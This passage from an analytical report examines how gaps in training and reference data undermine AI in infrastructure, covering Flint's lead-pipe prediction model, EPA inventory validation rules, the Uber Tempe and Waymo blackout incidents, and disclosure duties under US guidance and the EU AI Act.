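The model correctly classified 91.6% of 1,606 homes held back from training. Labelling every line hazardous would have been right about three-quarters of the time, because about that share of all the lines checked were hazardous. The researchers had chosen the test homes at random, so many probably had close neighbours in the training data, and neighbouring homes often have the same pipes. In a follow-up, *Getting the Lead Out*, Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) tested the model on whole neighbourhoods kept out of training, which is closer to predicting an area where nobody has dug.

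### Convenient digs and random digs

The first excavations gave a misleading picture of the city. Officials had chosen homes with high lead levels in the water or with vulnerable residents, and most of these homes were in three neighbourhoods. Of the first 171 excavations in the main programme, 165 found lead, although the records had suggested lead at only 40% of those homes. In November 2016 the researchers estimated that Flint would have to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 lines.

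That figure was too high. By the end of 2018, crews had replaced about 7,800 lines, and one of the researchers estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 hazardous lines remained, for a total of 12,800 to 13,900. The totals may not cover exactly the same homes, because about a third of Flint's housing was empty.

An invented example shows how a convenient sample produces such an error. Suppose a city has 1,000 lines in an old district, 60% of them lead, and 9,000 in newer districts, 5% of them lead. The city has 1,050 lead lines, or 10.5% of the total. Crews dig 180 holes in the old district and 20 elsewhere, and find lead in about 109 of the 200. Applying that rate to the whole city would give an estimate of 5,450 lead lines, more than five times the true number.

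A model that accounts for district can avoid much of this error, but it has data from only 20 digs for 90% of the city. If crews chose those 20 sites because of bad water tests, even the estimate for the newer districts will be too high. With 200 holes at randomly chosen addresses, the city would expect to find about 21 lead lines, and its estimate would usually fall within about four percentage points of the truth. Random digging finds far less lead per hole, but it also gives the city data on where there is no lead.

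Full excavation was too expensive for this purpose. Abernethy and colleagues persuaded the city to use hydrovac trucks, which loosen soil with a jet of water and suck it out of a small hole. An inspection could cost as little as $250, compared with at least $2,500 for an excavation. The researchers inspected some homes to represent the city and others because the model was uncertain about them.

Hydrovac inspections failed 20% to 25% of the time because the trucks cannot dig through pavement, so homes with paved ground over the pipe were less likely to enter the sample. Inspections through the small holes also missed some lead. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), first published in *The Atlantic*, reports that in 2018 crews discovered lead in pipes that had looked like copper. Because errors of this kind all mistake lead for a safe material, a model that learns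 from them will classify some lead lines as safe.

### What happened when the digging stopped following the model

Through 2017, crews inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70%. At the end of that year the city hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, which did not use the model's predictions. The mayor also wanted crews to work in every ward and at every house on the selected blocks, partly because residents asked why crews had checked a neighbour's home and not theirs. By mid-December 2018, crews had inspected another 10,531 properties and found hazardous lines at 1,567, a hit rate of 15%.

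Webb and colleagues calculate what this meant for the budget. Contractors received $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a hole that led to none, so with a hit rate of r, each replaced line costs:

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1) dollars

At 70%, that is about $6,300 per line. At 15%, it is $22,000.

The change of method explains only part of the drop. The 2017 teams had already removed many of the lines in the areas with the most lead, and the city had less lead than people had believed. But plenty remained in places the 2018 crews hardly visited. Between January and August 2018, they dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward and found lead at 156. In the Second Ward, they dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46. An analysis submitted to a court concluded that the year's digging had found lead less often than digging at randomly chosen homes would have, according to a local news report quoted by Water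 Online (2019).

After a lawsuit, the city went back to the model in 2019, and the hit rate returned almost to its former level. The recovery is good evidence that the model's ranking was useful, though Webb and colleagues were assessing their own work. It is weaker evidence that the city needed machine learning, because a simple rule that sent crews to the older central areas would also have raised the hit rate.

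The 2018 digs also tested the model in areas that crews would have avoided had they followed its predictions. In the five precincts with the most excavations, the predictions implied about 300 hazardous lines among 1,565 digs, but crews found about 130. In three precincts with very high predictions, the model implied about 63 among 74 digs, and crews found about 73. The model ranked the precincts roughly correctly, but its probabilities were too high where lead was rare and too low where it was common. The step that pulls estimates towards the city average may have contributed to these errors, as may the early digs at homes where officials expected lead.

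Such errors are tolerable when the only decision is where to dig next, but they matter more when setting a citywide budget or telling a family that its line is safe. The mayor responded with a plan to expose every line in the city. Michigan Public (2019) reports that one of the modellers welcomed the plan but argued that the model could still be used to set the order of work.

### Lines of unknown material across the United States

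Flint's pipe records were not unusual. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Update to the 7th Drinking Water Infrastructure Needs Survey and Assessment* (2025) reports that most water systems surveyed in 2021 had no inventory of their service lines. A federal rule then required every system to submit one by October 2024, but some had little information to include. *Looking for Clues on Lead Service Line Inventories*, an analysis of the updated survey by the environmental policy group EPIC, found that 517 systems had listed all their lines as unknown in that survey, which preceded the inventories.

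EPA's *2025 Update to the 7th Drinking Water Infrastructure Needs Survey and Assessment* (2025) uses the new inventories to estimate that the country has 4 million lead lines, including galvanised ones that need replacing. Utilities reported 3 million of these, and the agency predicted that the other million are among the lines of unknown material. NRDC's *EPA Now Says There Aren't 9 Million Lead Pipes* puts the number of unknown lines at more than 24 million.

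EPA's prediction uses a simple model that takes each state's share of lead among lines of known material and applies it to the unknown ones. That would be right if utilities had lost their records at random, but in Flint, lines without a record were far more often hazardous than lines recorded as copper. The model could also overestimate lead. EPIC's *What Best Available Data Tells Us About Lead Service Lines* notes that many lines once listed as unknown have turned out not to be lead, but those may have been the easiest to identify, for instance because the houses were new.

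Another assumption more clearly lowers the estimate, and it does so in two ways. If a state reported no inventory data for a water system, EPA counted all of that system's lines as non-lead. Suppose a state has 100,000 lead lines, 900,000 non-lead lines and 500,000 unknown lines. The lead share of the known lines is 10%, so the method predicts 50,000 lead lines among the unknowns. Now suppose the state also has systems with no reported data and a million lines between them. EPA's method counts none of those lines as lead. It also adds them to the non-lead total, which reduces the lead share to 5% and the prediction for the 500,000 unknown lines to 25,000.

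NRDC, an environmental group that sued Flint, criticises this assumption and considers the national figure far too low. The earlier estimate of 9 million was also poorly supported, since it drew on the 2021 survey. The agency uses each state's share of the projected total to divide federal funds for replacing lead lines.

### Rules for checking predictions

EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (August 2026) encourages water systems to use predictive models, including AI, to identify service lines whose material is unknown. A state regulator has to approve the method. In the simplest version, a utility inspects a random sample of its unknown lines and, if it finds no lead, may classify the rest as non-lead. If it finds some, it may have to model each neighbourhood separately or use another method.

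Utilities have a financial reason to classify lines as non-lead. From November 2027, lines that are still unknown will count as lead for the purpose of replacement, as PBS Wisconsin reports. An independent check is therefore important, and the federal rule includes one. EPA (2024) sets out the steps in a fact sheet:

1. The utility lists the lines it has classified as non-lead. It leaves out those with records of installation after a lead ban, those that someone has already inspected at two points, and replaced lines.
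2. It selects lines from this list at random: 20% of a list shorter than 1,500, and between 322 and 384 lines from a longer one.
3. It looks at the outside of each selected line at two points or more. If the owner refuses access, it picks another line at random.
4. It reports any lead to the state, along with the method that missed it, and considers whether other lines need reclassifying.

The agency's invented example shows why the selection has to be random. The chief operator of a small system has seen more than 200 service lines in 23 years and never found lead. He saw those lines because they needed repair or maintenance, so they are a convenience sample. The state accepts his signed statement as evidence, but the system must still inspect a random 20% of its lines. The State of Oregon also warns against choosing unknown lines by any specific criterion, and the Kentucky Division of Water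 wants the sample to represent the whole distribution system.

The largest required sample, 384, comes from the standard formula for estimating a share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. It is less suited to finding rare lead. If a utility with 60,000 lines on its list inspects 384 and finds no lead, the true share could still be almost 0.8%, or about 470 lines. If the city has one forgotten neighbourhood with 300 lead lines, the sample has about a 15% chance of missing all of them. Sampling each neighbourhood separately would reduce that risk but require many more inspections.

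Replacing homes that refuse access can also bias the result. If landlords of old rental properties refuse more often than other owners, the sample will contain too few of their pipes. The fact sheet sets no error rate at which a method fails, so the consequences of errors depend on the state.

Most systems have until the end of 2034 to complete the check and until the end of 2037 to identify every unknown line. A utility that does equally strict inspections before November 2027 can ask for a waiver. The waiver makes sense when the inspections are a simple random sample or a separate test of the model. If the model was also trained on those inspections, they would no longer be an independent test.

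The rule was under challenge in late 2026. The American Water Works Association, a utility industry group, argues that EPA has no authority over pipes on private land and that replacing lead lines within ten years is not feasible. Associated Press' *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026) reported in February that the administration had chosen to defend the rule. A federal court was due to hear the case on 30 September, according to *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026), a statement from NRDC, which is a party to the case. These arguments concern replacement rather than validation, but the same rule requires both.

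### Pipes that broke before the records began

Utilities also use models to predict which water mains will break, and these models often learn from short records. Many utilities find their failure data sparse or inconsistent, according to an article in the trade magazine Pumps & Systems. A software vendor wrote the article, which is mainly about pumps and motors.

A short record of pipe breaks also leaves out pipes that failed and left the network before recording began. Suppose a utility laid 1,000 mains in 1950, half from a weak batch with a 4% chance of failing each year and half from a strong batch with a 0.5% chance. It replaces each failed main with a different type of pipe. By 2000, when it starts to keep records, about 65 of the weak mains and 389 of the strong ones remain. These survivors fail at an average rate of 1% a year, compared with 2.25% when the mains were new. A model trained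 on the survivors will underestimate failures by more than half in a younger network with the same two batches.

Analysts can partly correct for this by counting each pipe only from the age at which the records first cover it, so that the model does not treat the unrecorded years as years without breaks. The weak pipes are still missing from the data, so the utility needs evidence from elsewhere, such as another network's longer record.

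### Errors that show within a day and errors that stay buried

French demand was recorded every half-hour, whatever the forecast had been, so within a month of the lockdown the researchers had about 1,500 new outcomes for the whole country at no extra cost. In Flint, crews needed almost two years to inspect 8,833 homes, and each result covered only one address that somebody had chosen. A forecaster can adapt a demand model by waiting for more data, but waiting does not help a water utility find a line it has wrongly classified as safe, because the utility has no reason to dig there.

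Even fast feedback does not show how much each cause contributed to an error. Some of the French error came from a model that had learned outdated habits, and some from behaviour that changed daily and would have been hard to predict with any training data. The extra error that remained in the first month after adaptation may reflect the second cause, or only the limits of the methods. Nobody can repeat the lockdown with a better-prepared model to find out.

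Flint is harder still to interpret. In 2018 the city changed its contractor, the areas it covered and how it chose homes. It later changed its digging method too. Meanwhile, the number of lead lines left to find was falling. The low hit rate reflects all of these changes. To isolate the model's effect, the city would have had to randomly assign some crews to follow the model and others to follow the old plan.

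Neither case includes a measure of the harm the errors caused. The French scores are in megawatts and do not show how much the extra reserves cost or whether the grid came close to an outage. Flint's hit rates count pipes and do not include an estimate of how much lead people drank while they waited for a crew.

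## What incident investigations and surveys of practitioners show

The records from France and Flint cover thousands of outcomes but can't separate the causes of each error. Incident investigators can go through a system's logs second by second and interview the people involved. An incident is good evidence of a data gap only if an official investigation, or the operator's own account, connects the error to something missing from the system's data or design. A news report that an AI system failed is not enough. Cyber intrusions raise different questions, because someone causes them on purpose.

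Two well-documented cases come from transport. In energy, ERCOT's account of its price anomalies would also qualify, but that case did not involve a learned model.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

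| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
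| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was still about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated her as stationary after most changes, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so would have helped only if the classification had lasted, because the software was not designed to expect people to cross away from crosswalks and had to predict their paths there from observed movement alone.

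The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms from causing violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. Its design did not allow hard braking merely to soften a crash.

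By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 miles per hour under Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake. It was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room to stop if the software had reacted at once.

Uber knew that people crossed mid-block but did not design the system for it, so a shortage of data does not explain this failure well. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its test drivers told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training prepared them for jaywalkers. Too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night may have contributed to the unstable classifications, but the NTSB attributes the instability to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

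The official probable cause is the test driver's failure to watch the road. She was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly and supervised its drivers badly. The company had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision.

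### Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed them to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a taxi sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

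In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how this procedure broke down. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the vehicles had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and the remote workers fell behind. Some vehicles waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

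Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these cases, the vehicle later drove on by itself. People had to move the rest, which city officials put at more than 60, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, states that at least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

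An invented example shows how a cautious rule can work for months and then fail within minutes. Suppose 30 remote workers each answer one vehicle's request a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, no vehicle waits long. If 40 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after 20 minutes 200 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes almost seven minutes to answer. Each request may be sensible by itself, but the backlog builds when a single event makes hundreds of vehicles ask at the same time.

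Waymo gave a similar explanation, saying that it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

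An operating procedure that the fleet had outgrown therefore explains the incident best. Missing reference data also contributed, because the vehicles could detect that a light was dark but had little information about the surrounding power cut. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and its product manager told city supervisors that vehicles there no longer need to request help at dark lights. The company has also set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests.

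The evidence is weaker than for Tempe because most of it comes from Waymo, which was asking the same regulator not to make new rules about the event. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that two state agencies were looking into the event. A fix for power cuts also does not prepare a fleet for other rare conditions. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo updated the software, but another of its vehicles later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

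### A collapsed bridge on a navigation map

Navigation services offer a purer but less well-established example of stale reference data. In September 2022, a man in Hickory, North Carolina, died when he drove off a bridge that had partly collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google in 2023, alleging that he was following directions from Google Maps and that local people had told the company about the collapse years before.

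If those claims are right, better route-finding would not have helped, because the map still showed the quickest route crossing a bridge that no longer existed. But a lawsuit presents one side's case, so it is neither an official finding nor an operator's own account. The family also alleged that the road had no barriers or warning signs. If so, a physical safeguard was missing as well as a map update.

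### Data problems that practitioners describe

Most data problems never lead to an accident or a lawsuit, so researchers have to ask the people who work with the data. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States for *“Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work”*. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data sets off a chain of later harms, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

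The most common trigger, which affected 54.7% of the practitioners, was the move from tidy training data to a changeable physical world. That fits infrastructure, where sensors age and equipment changes. But the practitioners worked in fields such as health care and agriculture, and the researchers did not choose them at random. The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, not of AI systems, so it doesn't measure how often a utility's model goes wrong. The study's more useful finding is that practitioners often discovered the damage long after the mistake that caused it, when it was harder to repair.

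### Federal risk assessments without likelihoods

In October 2023, a presidential order required the US agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared them with six basic steps of risk assessment.

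| Step | Assessments that fully completed it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those remedies to the risks | 0 |

Only one assessment gave the likelihood of a risk. Without likelihoods, an agency can't rank an error that happens every week against one that might happen once in a century, or tell which remedy to fund first. One assessment listed risks from using AI to run networks and mentioned several strategies for keeping the networks reliable, without identifying them.

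The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of data on AI uses and risks. The guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had also left out likelihood. Officials at CISA, the DHS agency that coordinates the work, said that little historical data existed and that it might remain scarce, so better guidance can fix only part of the problem. An agency that estimates likelihood without any records would do better in a review like GAO's, which checked whether the assessments contained each element, but would know no more about the risk. The assessments also covered deliberate attacks, so even complete ones would not have isolated errors caused by data gaps.

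GAO recommended that DHS quickly correct its guidance. DHS agreed and expected to finish by the end of March 2025. According to GAO's status page, the recommendation was still open in February 2026 and the expected date had moved to 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a wider federal review of infrastructure policy, which had paused the presidential memorandum that the work depends on.

### Small operators and their records

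National assessments treat each sector as a unit, although a big-city utility and a water provider with a few thousand customers have very different records. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop that CSET held in June 2024 with people from government, research, industry and five infrastructure sectors, including energy and water. Participants repeatedly raised the gap in resources between large and small operators.

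Small utilities often run old or custom-built operational technology that records little data or has no digital output, and preparing the data they do have for a model takes time and money. Buying a model trained elsewhere may not help, even if it was trained on the same type of machine, because small utilities often configure their machines to suit their own needs.

Small operators also have fewer staff who could spot a bad prediction, and little say in the standards they would have to follow. Testing is a problem even for large operators. Crichton and colleagues note that thorough tests can be too expensive or technically impossible where an AI system would control physical equipment.

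Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the workshop and its report. The conclusion that small operators need help to adopt AI suits the company's commercial interests, though that doesn't make it wrong. The workshop supports the claim that the difference exists, but it produced no figures on how many operators have poor data or how many errors result.

### Why incident counts do not give a rate

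Calculating an incident rate requires both the number of incidents and the amount of AI use that produced them. The amount of use is unknown. The American energy, water and financial sectors contain thousands of organisations, and Crichton and colleagues could not establish how many of them use AI or what they use it for.

The number of incidents is also poorly known, because an error is counted only if staff notice it, trace its cause and report it. Suppose data gaps cause 1,000 errors in a year. If staff notice 30% of them, trace the cause of 20% of those, and report half of what they trace, the count is 30. If engineers become twice as good at tracing causes the next year, the count rises to 60, although the systems are no worse. Large operators have more AI and more people to check it, so they may also report more incidents than small operators whose models are less accurate.

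Reporting depends partly on what counts as an incident. Participants in the CSET workshop could not say what separates an AI incident from a cyber incident or an ordinary safety incident. They disagreed about whether operators should report AI failures through formal channels or to informal public databases. Legal duties to report also differ between sectors and countries.

A company may give only a partial answer at first, even when a regulator asks directly. At a conference before the California commission on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative mentioned only a "small number of instances" in which stalled vehicles had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed its figures on stops were confidential. Three weeks later it voluntarily released the total, 1,593, but reserved the right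 to keep such figures secret in its regular reports.

The total of 1,593 stops includes those for heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour and routine road conditions. Waymo maintains that only an expert review of each stop could show for certain whether the vehicle needed remote help. Dividing the total by 7,000 crossings would therefore not give the failure rate at dark traffic lights.

A record with no pedestrian collisions can also hide a substantial risk. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them. The test car hit a bollard or a parked car in two, and a passer-by vandalised it in the other two. None involved a collision with a pedestrian. If the 50,000 trips on the Tempe route were independent and free of such collisions, they would rule out, with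 95% confidence, only a pedestrian collision rate above about one in 17,000 trips. The risk could still be high enough that a fleet driving the route thousands of times a month would be expected to hit someone within the year.

Near misses could give earlier warning, but only if someone records them. Uber's test drivers could mark unusual behaviour by the system on a tablet in the car, but a driver looking at her phone would not have seen a pedestrian step back in time, and so could not have reported it.

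## What vendors and developers disclose about their data

Incident counts can't tell an operator how often a product will fail on its own network. A description of the training data can at least show where failures are likely, and the operator can ask for one before it buys. To foresee the errors described so far, it would need to know seven things:

- the period that the data cover
- the places that they cover
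- which rare conditions they include, with the number of examples of each
- how people or instruments collected the records
- which omissions the vendor knows about
- the knowledge cutoff of any language model in the product
- the region of validity, meaning the range of conditions in which someone has tested the model and found its performance acceptable

### A specimen disclosure for a pipe-failure model

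The table shows how a vendor might answer for an invented product. The product combines a model that estimates each water main's chance of bursting in the next year with a chatbot that answers repair crews' questions.

| Entry | Disclosure | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Bursts from January 2009 to December 2021. | Stale data: the model has learned nothing from later changes, such as higher water pressure or drier summers. |
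| Places | Three inland cities. One supplied 82% of the bursts. | Distribution shift: burst rates in coastal soil may be quite different. |
| Rare conditions | Two winters of severe frost. 31 bursts in asbestos-cement mains, four of them in severe frost. | Sparse data: predictions for asbestos cement in a hard winter depend on four cases. |
| Collection | Burst dates come from repair crews' job sheets. Pipe materials come from asset registers that nobody checked on site. | Uneven documentation: where a register lists the wrong material, the model has learned from mislabelled pipes. |
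| Known omissions | Two of the cities delete a main from the register when they replace it. | Records missing because of the outcome: the model will probably underestimate the risk of old mains. |
| Knowledge cutoff | The chatbot's language model has a stated cutoff of June 2024. The vendor last updated its repair manuals in 2023. | Outdated answers: the chatbot may give a repair procedure that has since changed. |
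| Region of validity | Tested on iron mains 80 to 400 mm wide in the same three cities. Not tested on plastic. | Unmeasured error: nobody knows how reliable a prediction for a plastic main is. |

Suppose a coastal town is considering this product, and 40% of its mains are plastic. The last entry shows that nobody has tested the model on those mains. The entry on places shows that even the town's iron mains may lie in soil unlike any in the training data.

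The number of examples matters as much as the list of conditions. A vendor could truthfully claim that its data "include asbestos cement and severe frost". If bursts occur independently, 31 bursts are enough to estimate the average burst rate for asbestos cement to within about a third either way. With only four bursts in severe frost, the true rate in those conditions could be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to two and a half times it. But bursts in the same cold spell share a cause, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

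Even a perfect disclosure is of limited use to an operator that doesn't know its own network. Utilities with the worst records are the least able to act on the warning, although they need it most. If the town's register leaves out pipe materials, for example, staff can't tell which mains fall outside the region of validity.

### Datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

The specimen draws on two existing kinds of document, datasheets and model cards. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet answers standard questions about why and how someone collected the data, what they contain and which uses they suit. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards to report a trained model's intended uses, its limitations and the conditions in which its developers evaluated it, as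 Erfan, Ryan and Rahman recount in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). The specimen's entry on omissions would belong in a datasheet, and its region of validity in a model card.

Software engineers have a different tradition, the bill of materials, which *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces back to manufacturing, where it listed a product's parts. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components in a machine-readable form, so that a company can find out what software it runs and where each part came from. The common SBOM formats don't capture everything an AI system depends on, so an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds items such as the datasets and pretrained models that developers used to build the system.

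An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) would help an operator with dozens of AI products. If a dataset of pipe bursts turned out to contain wrong dates, staff could search the AIBOMs for every product trained on it. But if an AIBOM only named the dataset, the operator would still need a datasheet to learn that the dataset leaves out replaced mains.

### Vendor terms in the joint guidance

None of these documents is specific to infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025), published on 3 December, gives advice to infrastructure operators. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law.

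CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to demand several things from the vendors of operational technology:

- a contract that gives explicit details of a product's AI features
- an SBOM, with information about the supply chain of the AI models, such as where they are hosted
- notice if the vendor finds any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor may use the operator's data, including whether it may train on them
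- an answer on whether the product can work without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud
- control over when AI features are switched on or off

Most of these terms concern security, and a vendor could meet them all without describing its training data. The SBOM would not supply that description either, because under a footnote in the guidance, an SBOM for AI needs only the same minimum elements as one for any other software. The footnote cites a G7 document for possible additions. The contract is a better place for the seven facts, because an operator can define "explicit details" to include them. A large utility may be able to insist on this, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

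The duty to give notice could do the most to expose data gaps. If one city found that the burst model missed failures in plastic pipe, the vendor would have to warn every utility that used it. However, the guidance sets no deadline, and it does not define improper advice, so a vendor might argue that a low risk score for a main that later burst was only an unlucky prediction.

The guidance also includes an invented example of an operator assessing an AI system that should detect generator failures 30 days in advance. The operator requires access to past sensor readings and maintenance records, and wants downtime to fall by 25%. The operator doesn't set a minimum number of past failures that the records must contain, although well-maintained generators may have had very few.

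### Documentation duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosures. Articles 10, 11 and 13 apply to high-risk systems, including some used in infrastructure. These articles take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots.

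| Article | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and a search for gaps that could prevent this | No one directly |
| 11 | Technical documentation, including the origin and scope of the training data and how the vendor selected them | Authorities and official assessors |
| 13 | Instructions for use, including the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may affect it and, where appropriate, information about the training data | The operator |
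| 53 | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | The public |

Article 10 deals most directly with data gaps, but data can be representative of a whole market and still suit one network badly. Suppose that 2% of Europe's water mains are asbestos cement, that 2% of a vendor's data describe such mains, and that its model is wrong in 30% of cases involving these mains and 5% of cases involving others. The average error rate across Europe is 5.5%, but in a town where 40% of the mains are asbestos cement, it is 15%. Article 10 also requires vendors to take account of the particular geographical setting where they intend the system to be used. That should help if the vendor has to treat the town as its own setting, but it should help less if "European water networks" counts as a specific enough setting.

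The operator would learn about such a problem mainly from the instructions for use. Article 13 covers known and foreseeable circumstances, so it does not cover weaknesses the vendor could not have anticipated. The words "where appropriate" also leave room to dispute how much the vendor must disclose about its data. The technical documentation should contain more, but the Act does not entitle the operator to see it.

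### The public summary of training content

Article 53 already applies, and the summary it requires is the only one of these documents available to the public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for what the summary must contain. Developers must state the types of data they used, their size within broad ranges, and their sources, such as public datasets, scraped websites, users' conversations and synthetic data. They must also describe how they removed illegal content.

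The summary is meant mainly to help people exercise their legal rights, such as authors who want to know whether a developer used their work. It therefore reveals little about what the training data covers on a particular network. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a large developer must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped. A developer that scraped a million domains would list 100,000, and a town water company's site could easily be among the other 900,000. Even if the site were listed, an engineer couldn't tell whether the developer had collected the current repair manual, an old one or only the billing page.

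The developer must also give the period in which it scraped the data. This period does not necessarily show how current the model's knowledge is, because a web page scraped in 2025 may describe a standard from 2009. A model's knowledge can also end earlier for some subjects than for others, as the experiments on effective cutoffs found.

Article 53 does not cover pipe-failure or demand-forecasting models because they are not general-purpose. For an operator, the summary is mainly relevant to chatbots and other tools built on a language model.

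### Compliance with the summary rule

The duty to publish training-data summaries began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to publish them for older ones. Large developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 contained only very brief descriptions of the training data. The following month, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

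The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By late 2026, many more summaries were available. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80. The group also listed 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that it believed needed a summary but for which it had found none.

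The group had graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency and usefulness. Only ten, from smaller developers and public projects, received at least a B+ for both. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+. More developers now publish a summary, but those from the largest companies are still vague or incomplete by this standard.

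The researchers graded how well each developer had filled in the template and whether people could use the answers to enforce their rights, not how much an engineer would learn. For example, the image company Bria AI received an A for usefulness although its model was trained only on licensed data, about which the template asks relatively little. The grading was not fully independent in the first five cases, because one researcher scored each summary and another then checked the scores.

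Developers can voluntarily disclose more about their data. The Polish project SpeakLeash used an optional field to describe the regional and linguistic character of its data, which include Polish legal and administrative texts. A developer could use the same field to list the engineering standards its data cover, by country and year.

### How much developers disclose elsewhere

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

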